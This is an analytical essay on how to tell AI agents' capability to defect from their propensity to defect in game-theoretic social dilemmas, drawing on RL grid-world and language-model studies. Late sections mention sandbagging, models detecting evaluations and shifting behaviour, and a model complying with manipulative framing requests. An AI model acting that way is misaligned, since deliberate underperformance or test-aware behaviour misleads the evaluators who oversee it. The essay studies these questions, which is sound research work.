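# Telling an AI agent's capability to defect from its propensity to defect

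## Social dilemmas and the agents tested in them

In tests where several AI agents share or compete for something, larger or newer agents sometimes attack rivals, free-ride or break agreements more often than smaller or older ones. They may be more inclined to do so, or they may just be able to find and carry out moves that a weaker agent would miss or bungle.

An AI agent here is a program that observes a situation and chooses its own actions. Researchers who study groups of these agents have taken most of their test situations from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and particularly from games called social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, all the players do better if they all cooperate, but each has a motive to defect, which means to serve itself at the expense of the others or the group.

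### Payoffs, greed and fear

The standard example of a social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a game of this form 100 times in a row in 1950. Albert Tucker added the story about two arrested accomplices, each free to inform on the other, a little later. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models on a version of the game. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, which game theorists call the reward (R). If both defect, each gets 1, the punishment (P). If only one defects, the defector gets 5, the temptation (T), and the cooperator gets 0, the sucker's payoff (S).

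If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. A player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way. But if both players do so, they earn 1 point each when they could have earned 3.

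Not every social dilemma has quite this structure. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a broader definition, under which a two-player game is a social dilemma if its payoffs satisfy four conditions:

1. R > P. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
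3. 2R > T + S. Steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

Affonso's payoffs meet the first three conditions, since 3 exceeds 1 and 0, and two players who took turns defecting would average only 2.5 points a round. Only the fourth condition gives players a reason to defect, and it covers two separate reasons. If T > R, a player gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates, which is usually called greed. If P > S, a player loses by cooperating with a partner who is going to defect, which is usually called fear. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, uses these words strictly for the payoff differences T − R and P − S, not for feelings, and the same usage makes sense for software.

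The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives. Two related games have one each, as these typical payoffs show.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other, a player gains by holding firm if the other swerves, but both get the worst result if neither swerves. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, so the only reason to hunt a hare instead is the worry that the partner will.

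Defection therefore means something different from game to game. An agent that defects in Chicken is trying to get a higher payoff, while one that defects in Stag Hunt may doubt its partner or may have failed to see that hunting stag together is both stable and better. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of language models on Stag Hunt and found that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly had trouble finding and playing the better outcome, though neither could have gained by deserting a partner who stuck to the stag. It would be odd to interpret that failure as aggression, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma the same lapse would look exactly like greed.

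Larger groups usually play a public goods game. In the three-player version in *CoopEval*, each player in effect holds 1 point and either keeps it or puts it into a pot. The pot grows by half, and all three players split it equally, whether or not they contributed. Each player ends with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 point if nobody does. If only two contribute, they end with 1 point each and the free-rider ends with 2. A contributor gets back only half of its own point, so contributing leaves it half a point worse off whatever the others do, while the group as a whole gains half a point. The same dilemma arises whenever the multiplier (here 1.5) is above one and below the number of players.

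### One round or many

All this assumes a one-shot game, in which the players meet only once. If they meet again, a player who defects now can lose its partner's cooperation later, so even a wholly selfish player may do best by cooperating.

The arithmetic is short. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that another round follows. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first time it meets a defection and defects for ever after. A player who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − δ) points in total. A player who defects at once gets 5 points, and then 1 point for each further round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays better when

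δ > (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8, so a game lasted five rounds on average. With the payoffs above, the cooperator could then expect 15 points and the defector 9, so self-interest alone favoured cooperating. The language models they tested were instructed to maximise their own points. Averaged over four dilemmas, the models' payoffs were 7 per cent of the way from universal defection to universal cooperation in one-shot games, and 59 per cent of the way in repeated games.

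Repeating the game makes cooperation possible for selfish players, but defecting can still be sensible. If a player's partner will defect every round regardless, the player's best reply is to defect every round too, and the pair can stay stuck in mutual defection indefinitely.

A known last round changes the calculation again. Nobody can retaliate after round ten of ten, so the players should treat that round as a one-shot game and defect. But if both will defect in round ten, cooperating in round nine brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. People do not follow it very far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds.

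Language models vary greatly in how they play the final round. Affonso's prompts stated the number of rounds, usually ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time through round nine and then never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds. Affonso takes this final-round cooperation as a sign that these Claude models treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but concedes that they may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction to the choice. So even in the simplest of these games, it is hard to tell a cooperative agent from one that has not reasoned through the incentive to defect.

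### Two kinds of agent

The agents in this literature come from two quite different technologies, and the word "objective" means something different in each.

In the older work the agent is a neural network that starts out knowing nothing and learns by reinforcement, meaning trial and error with a numerical reward. Leibo and colleagues built theirs this way. Each agent saw a patch of a small grid world as coloured pixels and had eight possible actions, such as stepping forward, turning or firing a beam. For every action its network produced an estimate, Q, of the total reward to come, with later rewards counting for slightly less than immediate ones. After acting, the learning procedure corrected the estimate:

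Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is what the agent saw, a the action it took, r the reward it got, and s′ what it saw next; the maximum is over the actions a′ available to it at that point. The discount γ was 0.99 by default, and α sets the size of the correction. At first the agent acted at random, but by the end of training it took the action with the highest estimate about nine times in ten. It learned its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, from the reward alone.

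Such an agent has no instruction to obey or disobey. Leibo and colleagues also gave it no way to reason about the other player, which it treated as just another changing part of its environment. Learning this way can lead to cooperation as well as conflict. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* describes self-learning agents as coming to cooperate "without explicit intent to do so", and notes that researchers still dispute the conditions under which they do. In a grid world, though, an agent must learn more than which of two actions to choose. Defecting may mean tracking a moving rival and hitting it, and the agent has to acquire that skill while it finds out whether using it increases its reward.

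Before a language model plays a game, its developer has fitted it to an enormous body of text and then adjusted it further, often to make it helpful and harmless. The experimenter describes the game to it in words. Affonso's prompts contained the rules and payoffs, the history of play so far and a request to choose between two options. The options were labelled with neutral letters such as J and F, in random order, so that the model never had to pick something called "defect". Many experimenters also assign an objective. Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own total points, the usual assumption in game theory. A model that defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma under that instruction has followed it and correctly worked out which choice earns more points. With no such instruction, or with an instruction to serve the group, the same choice would be evidence of something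 else.

Language models pose extra difficulties because the classic games probably appear in their training text, and because rewording a game can change what they do even when the payoffs stay the same. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* makes both points and adds that if an agent is not competent enough to pursue its goal, what looks like cooperation or defection may not reflect any strategy.

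A score for joint success would have rated two models in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) as poor collaborators, but what they wrote before acting suggests they failed for different reasons. OpenAI's o3 wrote of "leverage" and "bargaining position" and called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the environment had no market. GPT-4.1-mini wrote about deliberately withholding things at a rate of only 0.3 per cent, and did badly through incompetence. This evidence is only suggestive, because what a model writes before acting may be a rationalisation and not the cause of the act.

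### Four meanings of scale

Claims that "larger" or "more capable" agents defect more often run together four different comparisons.

For agents that learn by reinforcement, scale usually means network size, which Leibo and colleagues measured as the number of hidden units, the internal nodes between input and output. Their default network had two layers of 32 units. An experimenter can increase the number of units, keep the game, reward and learning procedure the same, and train again from scratch. Any systematic change in behaviour then comes from network size, although how size causes the change still needs explaining. Leibo and colleagues found that increasing network size had opposite effects on defection in two games.

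For language models, the nearest equivalent is parameter count, the number of adjustable weights. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has about 70 billion. Hardly anyone outside the developers can train the same model at several sizes, and some developers don't publish parameter counts, so researchers often use product tiers such as Nano, Mini and Pro instead. Two tiers from one company may differ in their training as well as their size.

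Agents can also differ in how much they reason. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and in some models the user can turn this up, down or off. Tewolde and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, which holds the underlying model fixed. The effect of reasoning is much harder to isolate when a reasoning model is compared with a different, non-reasoning one. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that reasoning models are better at distinguishing dilemmas that look alike but have different payoff structures. That could come from the reasoning itself or from other differences in how those models were trained.

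Model generation is the loosest of the four. When a company replaces one version with the next, it may change the size, the training text, the human feedback and the amount of reasoning all at once. Affonso's results show that the net effect on cooperation can go either way. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash among Google's Flash models. If newer models defected merely because they were more capable, cooperation should have fallen in both families. Affonso attributes the shifts to changes in training, which is plausible, though a study of finished models cannot identify which changes were responsible.

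Affonso also suggests that cooperation rises with model size within a generation, since GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini only 6.3 per cent. This comparison is weaker than the one across generations, in which the four small models all faced the same opponents. GPT-5.4 played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each pairing, whereas GPT-5 Mini also played against fifteen other language models. Opponents matter a lot in repeated games. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its opponent had defected.

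Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models almost always defected in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned first, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. They speculate that this is because developers now train all their models, including the non-reasoning ones, on written-out reasoning from earlier models.

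## What capability and propensity to defect mean

An agent that often defects under given conditions has shown both the capability and the propensity to defect under them. Rare defection is harder to interpret, because the agent may be reluctant to defect, bad at it, or unaware that it had the option.

European regulators already treat ability and inclination as separate sources of danger. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, lists deception and long-range planning as capabilities, and collusion and conflict with other AI systems as propensities. A third list covers what a model's surroundings make possible, including affordances such as access to tools. The division is imperfect, because the propensities include "mis-coordination" with other systems, and an agent may fail to coordinate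 because it doesn't know how.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a practical reason to keep the lists separate: to estimate how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm, evaluators must also assess the system's propensity to use it. The paper says the science of evaluating capability and propensity is at an early stage.

### Capability as success if the agent tried

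*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) takes its definition from the philosophy of human abilities. It defines a model as able to do something if and only if the model would reliably succeed if it tried. This only has to hold under some set of background conditions, such as a suitable prompt.

Each part of the definition prevents a mistake. The reliability requirement rules out luck. A program that prints words at random will eventually print a correct proof, but nobody would say it can prove theorems. The allowance for conditions means that a bad setting doesn't count against an ability. Someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery still has that skill when the lighting is poor. The phrase "if it tried" rules out coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is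 no evidence that the model can add.

Harding and Sharadin say a model is trying to do something if aiming at that thing is the best explanation of its output, and they don't mean that it exerts effort or will. In their behavioural test, the output should change when something relevant to the task changes, but not when something irrelevant does. For example, an agent in a grid world that is trying to hit a rival should change its aim when the rival moves, but not when a wall is repainted. This example extends their test, which they wrote for language models. They left open what test would suit reinforcement learning agents.

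An agent's capability to defect is how reliably it would succeed at defecting if it tried. This capability comes in degrees and depends on the setting. Harding and Sharadin point out that a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to write hate speech but cannot exercise it there. Explaining an agent's defection rate in a test therefore requires knowing what the agent can do with that test's prompt, tools and opponents, rather than what it can do in general. Accordingly, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, want evaluators to specify both the exact system and its operating context, including the settings and computation budget.

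### Propensity as choice in stated conditions

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. One of its examples is a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system can find the best allocation when gender and age play no part, but when they do, its bias about them leads it to a worse one. Making the system better at assigning staff would not remove the bias.

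Propensity to defect is how often the agent chooses to defect, under stated conditions, when it sees the option and can take it. The conditions are part of the definition because changing them can easily change the propensity. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), researchers shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3 by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation.

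*Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) defines capability as what a model can do when asked directly and benignly, and propensity as what it tends to do when a user applies pressure. This suits the paper's subject, assistants for civic debate that campaigners might pressure. In a social dilemma, though, an agent can defect without anyone pressing it to, so the definition of propensity has to be wider.

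A low propensity to defect isn't always good, either. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues stress that a propensity, unlike a capability, can do harm by being either too high or too low. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that never defects gets nothing in every round against a partner that always defects.

Comprehension is a separate matter. It covers whether the agent understands the rules, sees that it can defect, and sees what defecting would bring. One could reasonably count this as a kind of capability, since agents can get better at it. But an agent that hasn't noticed it can attack has made no choice about attacking, whereas an agent that attacks and misses because of bad aim has already chosen to defect.

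The assigned objective is separate from both capability and propensity because the experimenter sets it. Two agents with the same tendencies may defect at very different rates if one is told to maximise its own points and the other is told to maximise the group's.

### Three factors in one rate

To defect successfully, an agent has to see the option, choose it, and carry it out. So

P(observed defection) = P(sees the option) × P(chooses it) × P(carries it out).

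The choice factor is a share of the occasions when the agent saw the option, and the last factor is a share of those when it also chose the option. The equation is then the chain rule of probability, so it holds whether or not the steps are independent.

Suppose agents in a game gather food and can knock a rival out of play for a while. A small agent notices 90 per cent of its chances to attack, acts on half of those, and hits one time in five, so it attacks successfully on 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09 of its chances. A larger agent notices and acts on its chances at the same rates but hits four times in five, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. The larger agent attacks successfully four times as often, though it is no more inclined to attack.

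The table adds two more invented agents.

| Agent | Sees the option | Chooses it | Carries it out | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and clumsy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Large and skilled | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Skilled but reluctant | 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| Skilled but unobservant | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.09 |

Three of these agents look equally peaceful in the last column, but they would respond very differently to further training. With perfect aim, the clumsy agent's rate would rise to 0.45 and the reluctant agent's only to 0.1125. A developer who wants to predict what the next version will do therefore needs the separate factors, even if only the rate matters to the rivals now.

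The rate is a lower bound on each of its factors, because none of them can exceed one. A large agent with a rate of 0.36 must choose to attack on at least 36 per cent of the chances it sees, and a small agent with a rate of 0.09 on at least 9 per cent. These ranges overlap from 36 per cent upward, so the agent with the higher rate may be less inclined to attack. If both agents see every chance, the small one could reach its rate by attacking on 90 per cent of them and succeeding one time in ten, and the large one by attacking on 40 per cent and succeeding nine times in ten. The large agent would then have four times the small agent's rate but be less than half as inclined to attack.

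The execution factor also depends on what the experimenter counts. If every shot counts as aggression, whether or not it hits, the factor drops out. The factor is close to one in a matrix game, where each player picks an option from a payoff table and defecting may take no more skill than naming a letter. Skill at carrying out the defection then explains very little, and the main task is to separate comprehension from choice.

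Educational testing has a similar model. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference rather than a direct measurement, because it presupposes a theory of what capability is. In one theory they describe, a pupil needs every skill that a question calls for. Working out 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction, so the model gives each skill a one if the pupil has it and a zero if not, then multiplies the two values. A single missing skill makes the product zero. The model also allows for a "slip", when a pupil who has all the skills answers wrongly, and a "guess", when a pupil who lacks at least one answers correctly.

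An agent that doesn't understand a social dilemma may defect by accident, which is the equivalent of a guess. Strictly, the three-factor product covers only deliberate defections, so the observed defection rate is that product plus the rate of accidental defections. An agent that picks at random between two options will defect half the time, even if it understands nothing about the game. GPT-4o split roughly evenly between cooperating and defecting in the one-shot games that Tewolde and colleagues ran. It could have been picking at random, or it could have understood the games and had no preference.

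Measuring the factors one at a time can understate how often an agent attacks successfully if the agent favours the chances where it is more likely to succeed. Suppose that half of its chances to attack are easy and half are hard, and that it notices all of them. It takes 90 per cent of the easy chances and succeeds in 90 per cent of those attacks; it takes 10 per cent of the hard ones and succeeds in 10 per cent of those. Its overall rate of successful attacks is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 per chance. It attacks on half its chances, and 82 per cent of those attacks succeed. But an experimenter who orders it to attack at every chance will record a success rate of only 50 per cent. Multiplying that by the half of its chances that it chooses to take gives 0.25, well below the true rate.

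Both figures for skill are correct. The 82 per cent describes the attacks the agent chooses, and the 50 per cent describes what it could do if it always tried. Harding and Sharadin's procedure for testing a capability discards outputs in which the model wasn't trying, so it would yield something like the 82 per cent. They warn against broad claims about a model that tries only on a narrow range of tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues similarly object that existing propensity tests fail to separate propensity from capability when the situations vary in difficulty. It is safest to estimate choice and skill within situations of similar difficulty and combine the estimates afterwards.

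### Four hard cases

An agent that shoots at every opportunity but never hits its rival looks peaceful if we count only hits. If its shots follow the rival's movements, however, it is trying to hit the rival but aims badly. Propensity covers only choices that the agent is able to carry out, and this agent is unable to hit its rival. The experimenter can therefore make the task easier, for example by holding the rival still at close range, and see what the agent does. If the shots go everywhere regardless of where the rival stands, it is a mistake to call the agent an aggressor. Early in training, when a learning agent still acts at random, a shot towards a rival does not show an inclination to hit it.

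If an agent is highly skilled at attacking but never attacks, its ordinary play won't reveal the skill, so someone has to get it to try. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, in which developers have used human ratings to train language models not to produce hate speech. They think this training leaves the ability intact and mainly changes how often the model tries, partly because a little further training undoes the effect and cleverly worded prompts get round it. An agent's restraint towards its rivals could be just as easy to undo, so the finding that it never attacks applies only to the prompts and situations that somebody has tested.

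An agent may also cooperate because it misread the rules. Suppose that in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma it thinks option J is defection, when J is actually cooperation, and it picks J every time. It has cooperated in every game, but only by choosing what it thought was the selfish option. If the misreading were corrected, it would defect in every game. If anything, its cooperation is evidence of a high propensity to defect, though nobody could tell this without finding out what it thought the options were.

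An agent that understands the Prisoner's Dilemma perfectly and defects when told to maximise its own score has a high propensity to defect under that instruction. It may not have a high propensity to defect in general, because it may only be obeying the instruction. If it still defected when told to maximise the group's total, obedience could not explain the defection. An agent that learns by reinforcement needs a reward, so there is no neutral version to compare it with. Experimenters can only train it under different rewards and see how its behaviour varies.

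### From "defects more" to "more disposed to defect"

Suppose larger agents defect more often than smaller ones in some test. To conclude that the larger agents are more disposed to defect, one has to accept four further claims.

1. Equal skill: the small agents would have succeeded just as often if they had tried.
2. Equal comprehension: the small agents saw the option and its consequences just as often.
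3. Same objective: all the agents were pursuing the same assigned goal, and took it in the same way.
4. Carry-over: what the agents did in the test is a fair guide to what they would do elsewhere.

The ratio of two agents' defection rates equals the ratio of their comprehension, times the ratio of their choices, times the ratio of their skill. Claims about comprehension and skill are therefore needed to attribute a difference in rates to choice. If the agents are equal in both, those two ratios are one, and a fourfold difference in rates must be a fourfold difference in choice. In the invented gathering game, however, the skill ratio was four.

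The assumption that agents are equally skilled is least plausible when defecting takes several steps. An agent with a larger network may well be better at tracking and hitting a moving rival that it sees as coloured pixels. Its success also depends on the opponent, because rivals with larger networks may be better at dodging. If an agent hits rivals with small networks 80 per cent of the time but rivals with large networks only 40 per cent of the time, its rate of successful attacks would be half as high against the large networks, even if it were equally inclined to attack both.

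An agent that understands a game better may defect more or less, depending on the game. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, it learns that defecting gives it a higher payoff. In a Stag Hunt, or a repeated game with a long future, it may learn that cooperating does. An experimenter who runs only one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas could therefore see defection rise with comprehension and mistake this for growing hostility. Quizzing the agents on the payoffs helps measure comprehension, but an agent that passes the quiz may still fail to use the answers when it plays.

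Two models given an identically worded objective may still pursue different things. A model trained to follow instructions more strictly will defect more when instructed to maximise its own points, and successive generations were trained differently. Affonso left the objective out of the prompt, which removes that influence but leaves each model to supply its own objective. That may be a better test of a model's default tendencies, but it gives the experimenter less control over what the models take the task to be.

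How well a test result carries over to real use depends on what Harding and Sharadin, following psychologists, call ecological validity, meaning how closely the test resembles the setting in which the system will work. A game played for points does not closely resemble bargaining over real supplies. The European Commission's chapter also lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a capability. If larger models are better at this, they may adjust their behaviour in tests more than smaller ones do, and this difference in capability would then look like a difference in propensity.

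Shah and colleagues found a result that seems to support this inference, but they didn't draw it. They asked several models to help one side in ten invented local disputes. In one condition, the user wanted the text to suggest that reasonable people already agreed. Claude Haiku refused or redirected the request every time. Claude Sonnet, the larger model, did so only a fifth of the time. Another language model, acting as judge, rated Sonnet's answers 3.4 out of 5 for manipulation and Haiku's 1.0. Shah and colleagues suspect that Sonnet was more likely to treat the request as answerable because it asked for this impression "without directly making false factual claims". They don't rule out differences in instruction-following or safety policy, or noise in a small pilot.

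Their own data give another reason for caution. When the user made a subtler request, for sharp framing and brief caveats, Haiku scored 2.6 for manipulation and Sonnet 2.5. So we can't say which model is more inclined to manipulate without specifying the kind of request. These scores measure compliance with a manipulative user rather than defection in a game, but the same reasoning applies to defection.

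### Goals, planning and Occam's razor

So far the problem has been too little information, but even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour would not be enough to reveal what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about machines that infer human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

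One formal model splits an agent's behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what the agent wants, and gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, and contains all of the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. The observer knows π completely and looks for a planner and reward function such that p(R) = π.

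Every possible reward function belongs to such a pair, because a planner can always return π whatever the reward function is. An agent that attacks at every chance could therefore "want" peace but have a planner whose output doesn't depend on what the agent wants.

This looks like a cheat, and the obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. No pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. And several absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

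- The agent wants nothing, and its planner outputs π regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and its planner always picks the highest reward. On this account, everything it does is exactly what it wants.
- The agent gets −1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and its planner always picks the lowest reward.

A sensible pair is not much simpler than these, or than its own opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the description is only two minus signs longer. So for every account in which an agent wants to harm its rival and plans well, there is another, about equally short, in which it wants to spare its rival and plans exactly backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that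 the account people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify the agent's particular biases. All this assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, which seems fair.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She might want money and be going by the odds. Or she might believe from Bob's confidence that he has the winning cards, and want to flatter him by letting him win. These goals are opposites here, but both lead her to call. Reading her decision procedure might show which goal she has, if we knew what its parts stood for. In practice, watching her play when she knows Bob's cards might also show it, though Armstrong and Mindermann add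 that people who judge one another this way already rely on many shared assumptions.

The clumsy agent and the reluctant agent in the table pose a milder problem, because they behave differently once the target is easy to hit. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, explains that if two theories make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, but either one can be used to make predictions. Someone who only wants to forecast defection can therefore ignore such pairs and concentrate on explanations that predict different behavior in some condition an experimenter could set up. Armstrong and Mindermann have more reason to worry about such pairs, because they have in mind a machine that acts on the preferences it infers. If it served the reverse of what people wanted, the result could be close to the worst possible.

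They still hope that a few modest assumptions about the planner and the reward would let an observer infer the rest. In the three-factor product, the observer can find the choice factor by dividing the product by the other two factors. If separate tests show that the large agent sees 90 per cent of its chances and hits 80 per cent of the time when it tries, its choice factor is 0.36/(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.5. This relies on an assumption about the planner, namely that the agent really tried during the skill test and is about as skilled when nobody has told it to attack. The assumption can fail because a model might deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. Developers who sign up to the European code undertake to minimise the risk of sandbagging in their evaluations. Still, assuming that the agent tried and that its skill carries over is a much smaller step than guessing its goals,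 and experimenters can probe that assumption.

An error in measured skill distorts the choice factor far more when skill is low, because the choice factor is calculated by dividing by the hit rate. If the large agent's true hit rate is between 0.7 and 0.9, its choice factor is between about 0.57 and 0.44. For the small agent, an equally wide range of hit rates, from 0.1 to 0.3, puts the choice factor between 1 and 0.33. Propensity is therefore hardest to estimate for weak agents, which serve as the baseline in claims about scale.

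### When skill shapes choice

A learning agent comes to choose what it has learned to do well, so its choices depend on its skill, even though the three-factor product makes the two look independent.

Suppose that an agent in the gathering game gives up 1 point of food to attack and gains 4 points if it hits. With a hit rate of e, its expected net gain is 4e − 1. An agent that hits one time in five loses 0.2 points per attack on average, and one that hits four times in five gains 2.2. Although both receive the same reward for the same results, trial and error will teach the clumsy agent to leave its rival alone and the skilled one to attack at nearly every chance. The switch comes at a hit rate of 0.25. Practice can strengthen the effect, since an agent that attacks more often has more opportunities to improve its aim. The original comparison, in which skill quadrupled while the rate of choosing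 to attack stayed at one half, therefore seems to be a rather special case.

This objection is right about the causes, but it doesn't show that capability and propensity are the same thing. In those conditions, the skilled agent has a higher propensity to attack because it has higher capability. It doesn't follow that the larger agent places more value on getting rid of its rival, because at any given hit rate the two agents would learn to make the same choice.

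It may be more accurate to think of a learning agent's propensity as a curve of how often it chooses to defect at each level of likely success. Greater skill moves the agent along its curve, while a change in its goals or in how it weighs risks shifts the curve itself. To find out which has happened, an experimenter has to independently vary the agent's size and the skill the attack requires, as in a two-by-two experiment.

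Some definitions of a language model's capability can blur the line between capability and propensity. Harding and Sharadin imagine safety training so effective that a model never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. Many people would say the model had lost the ability, even if it would still succeed if it tried. A definition could fit that judgment by counting only actions that are practically available to the model. Harding and Sharadin suggest that, for a text model, availability could just mean the probability that it produces the action. Under that definition, a model would count as barely able to defect because it is very unlikely to do so.

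*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how models learn to reason, counts a problem as within a model's reliable capability if the model's probability of solving it is above a threshold. This definition is sensible for problems that a model normally attempts. But applied to defection, it would class an agent that can defect but rarely does as incapable, and rewording the prompt could be enough to class the same agent as capable.

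Keeping the words "if it tried" avoids that result, but the definition is then awkward to apply to a model that nothing can induce to try. Harding and Sharadin propose the amount of computing needed for retraining as a natural measure of how hard it is to bring the behaviour out. A model that starts defecting after a few minutes of extra training already had most of what it needed. If it takes months, the training has probably taught the model to defect, and it would be misleading to say that the model had the capability all along.

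A language model often has its skills and habits before it starts a game, so its choices, unlike a grid-world agent's, need not come from practice at that game. But a model that reasons before acting can estimate its chances of success. If it holds back because it expects to fail, or to face retaliation it could not handle, it will look reluctant until its skill improves. Suppose its hit rate then rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which raises the share of opportunities it takes from 0.125 to 0.5. If comprehension stays at 0.9, this fourfold gain in skill raises its rate of successful defection sixteenfold, from 0.0225 to 0.36.

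## Network size and what learning agents can learn to do

Leibo and colleagues found opposite effects of network size in two games. Agents with larger networks fired at their rivals more in a contest over apples and worked together more in a hunt.

### Cooperation as a whole policy

In a matrix game, a player cooperates by picking one of two options. Leibo and colleagues objected that real social dilemmas unfold over time. People see only part of the situation, react to what others have started to do, and can cooperate to varying degrees. A fishing crew overfishes through hundreds of small decisions about where to go and how long to stay, and only the overall pattern is greedy.

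They therefore defined a sequential social dilemma, a game in which "cooperate" and "defect" are labels for whole policies. The researcher chooses a measure of social behaviour, such as how often a policy fires at a rival, and sets two thresholds. Policies that score below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither.

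The payoff to player i from a pair of policies is its expected total reward from the start of the game, with later rewards discounted:

V_i = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

R is this total when both players follow cooperative policies, and P is the total when both follow defecting ones. When a cooperative policy meets a defecting one, the defector's total is T and the cooperator's is S. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these four numbers meet the usual conditions for a social dilemma.

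The rules don't give these totals directly, so Leibo and colleagues estimated them. They trained agents in many versions of each game, then classed policies from the versions with the most peaceful play as cooperative and policies from the most hostile versions as defecting. They drew a policy for each player, ran one episode, and entered the rewards in the matching cell of a two-by-two table. They repeated this until the averages settled, and they call the result an empirical payoff matrix.

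The rules of an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma set the temptation payoff, T, but in an empirical payoff matrix T also depends on how well the defecting policies work. If every available defector aimed badly, T would be low, and the matrix might not show a dilemma.

### Gathering

In Gathering, players compete for apples in a grid world. A player gets 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hits don't add or subtract points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

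Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired its beam, relative to the time both players were in the game. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and training lasted 40 million steps. By the end, agents fired more in versions where apples grew back slowly or a tagged rival stayed away for longer. These differences appeared early in training. When further training changed an agent's rate of fire, the rate almost always rose.

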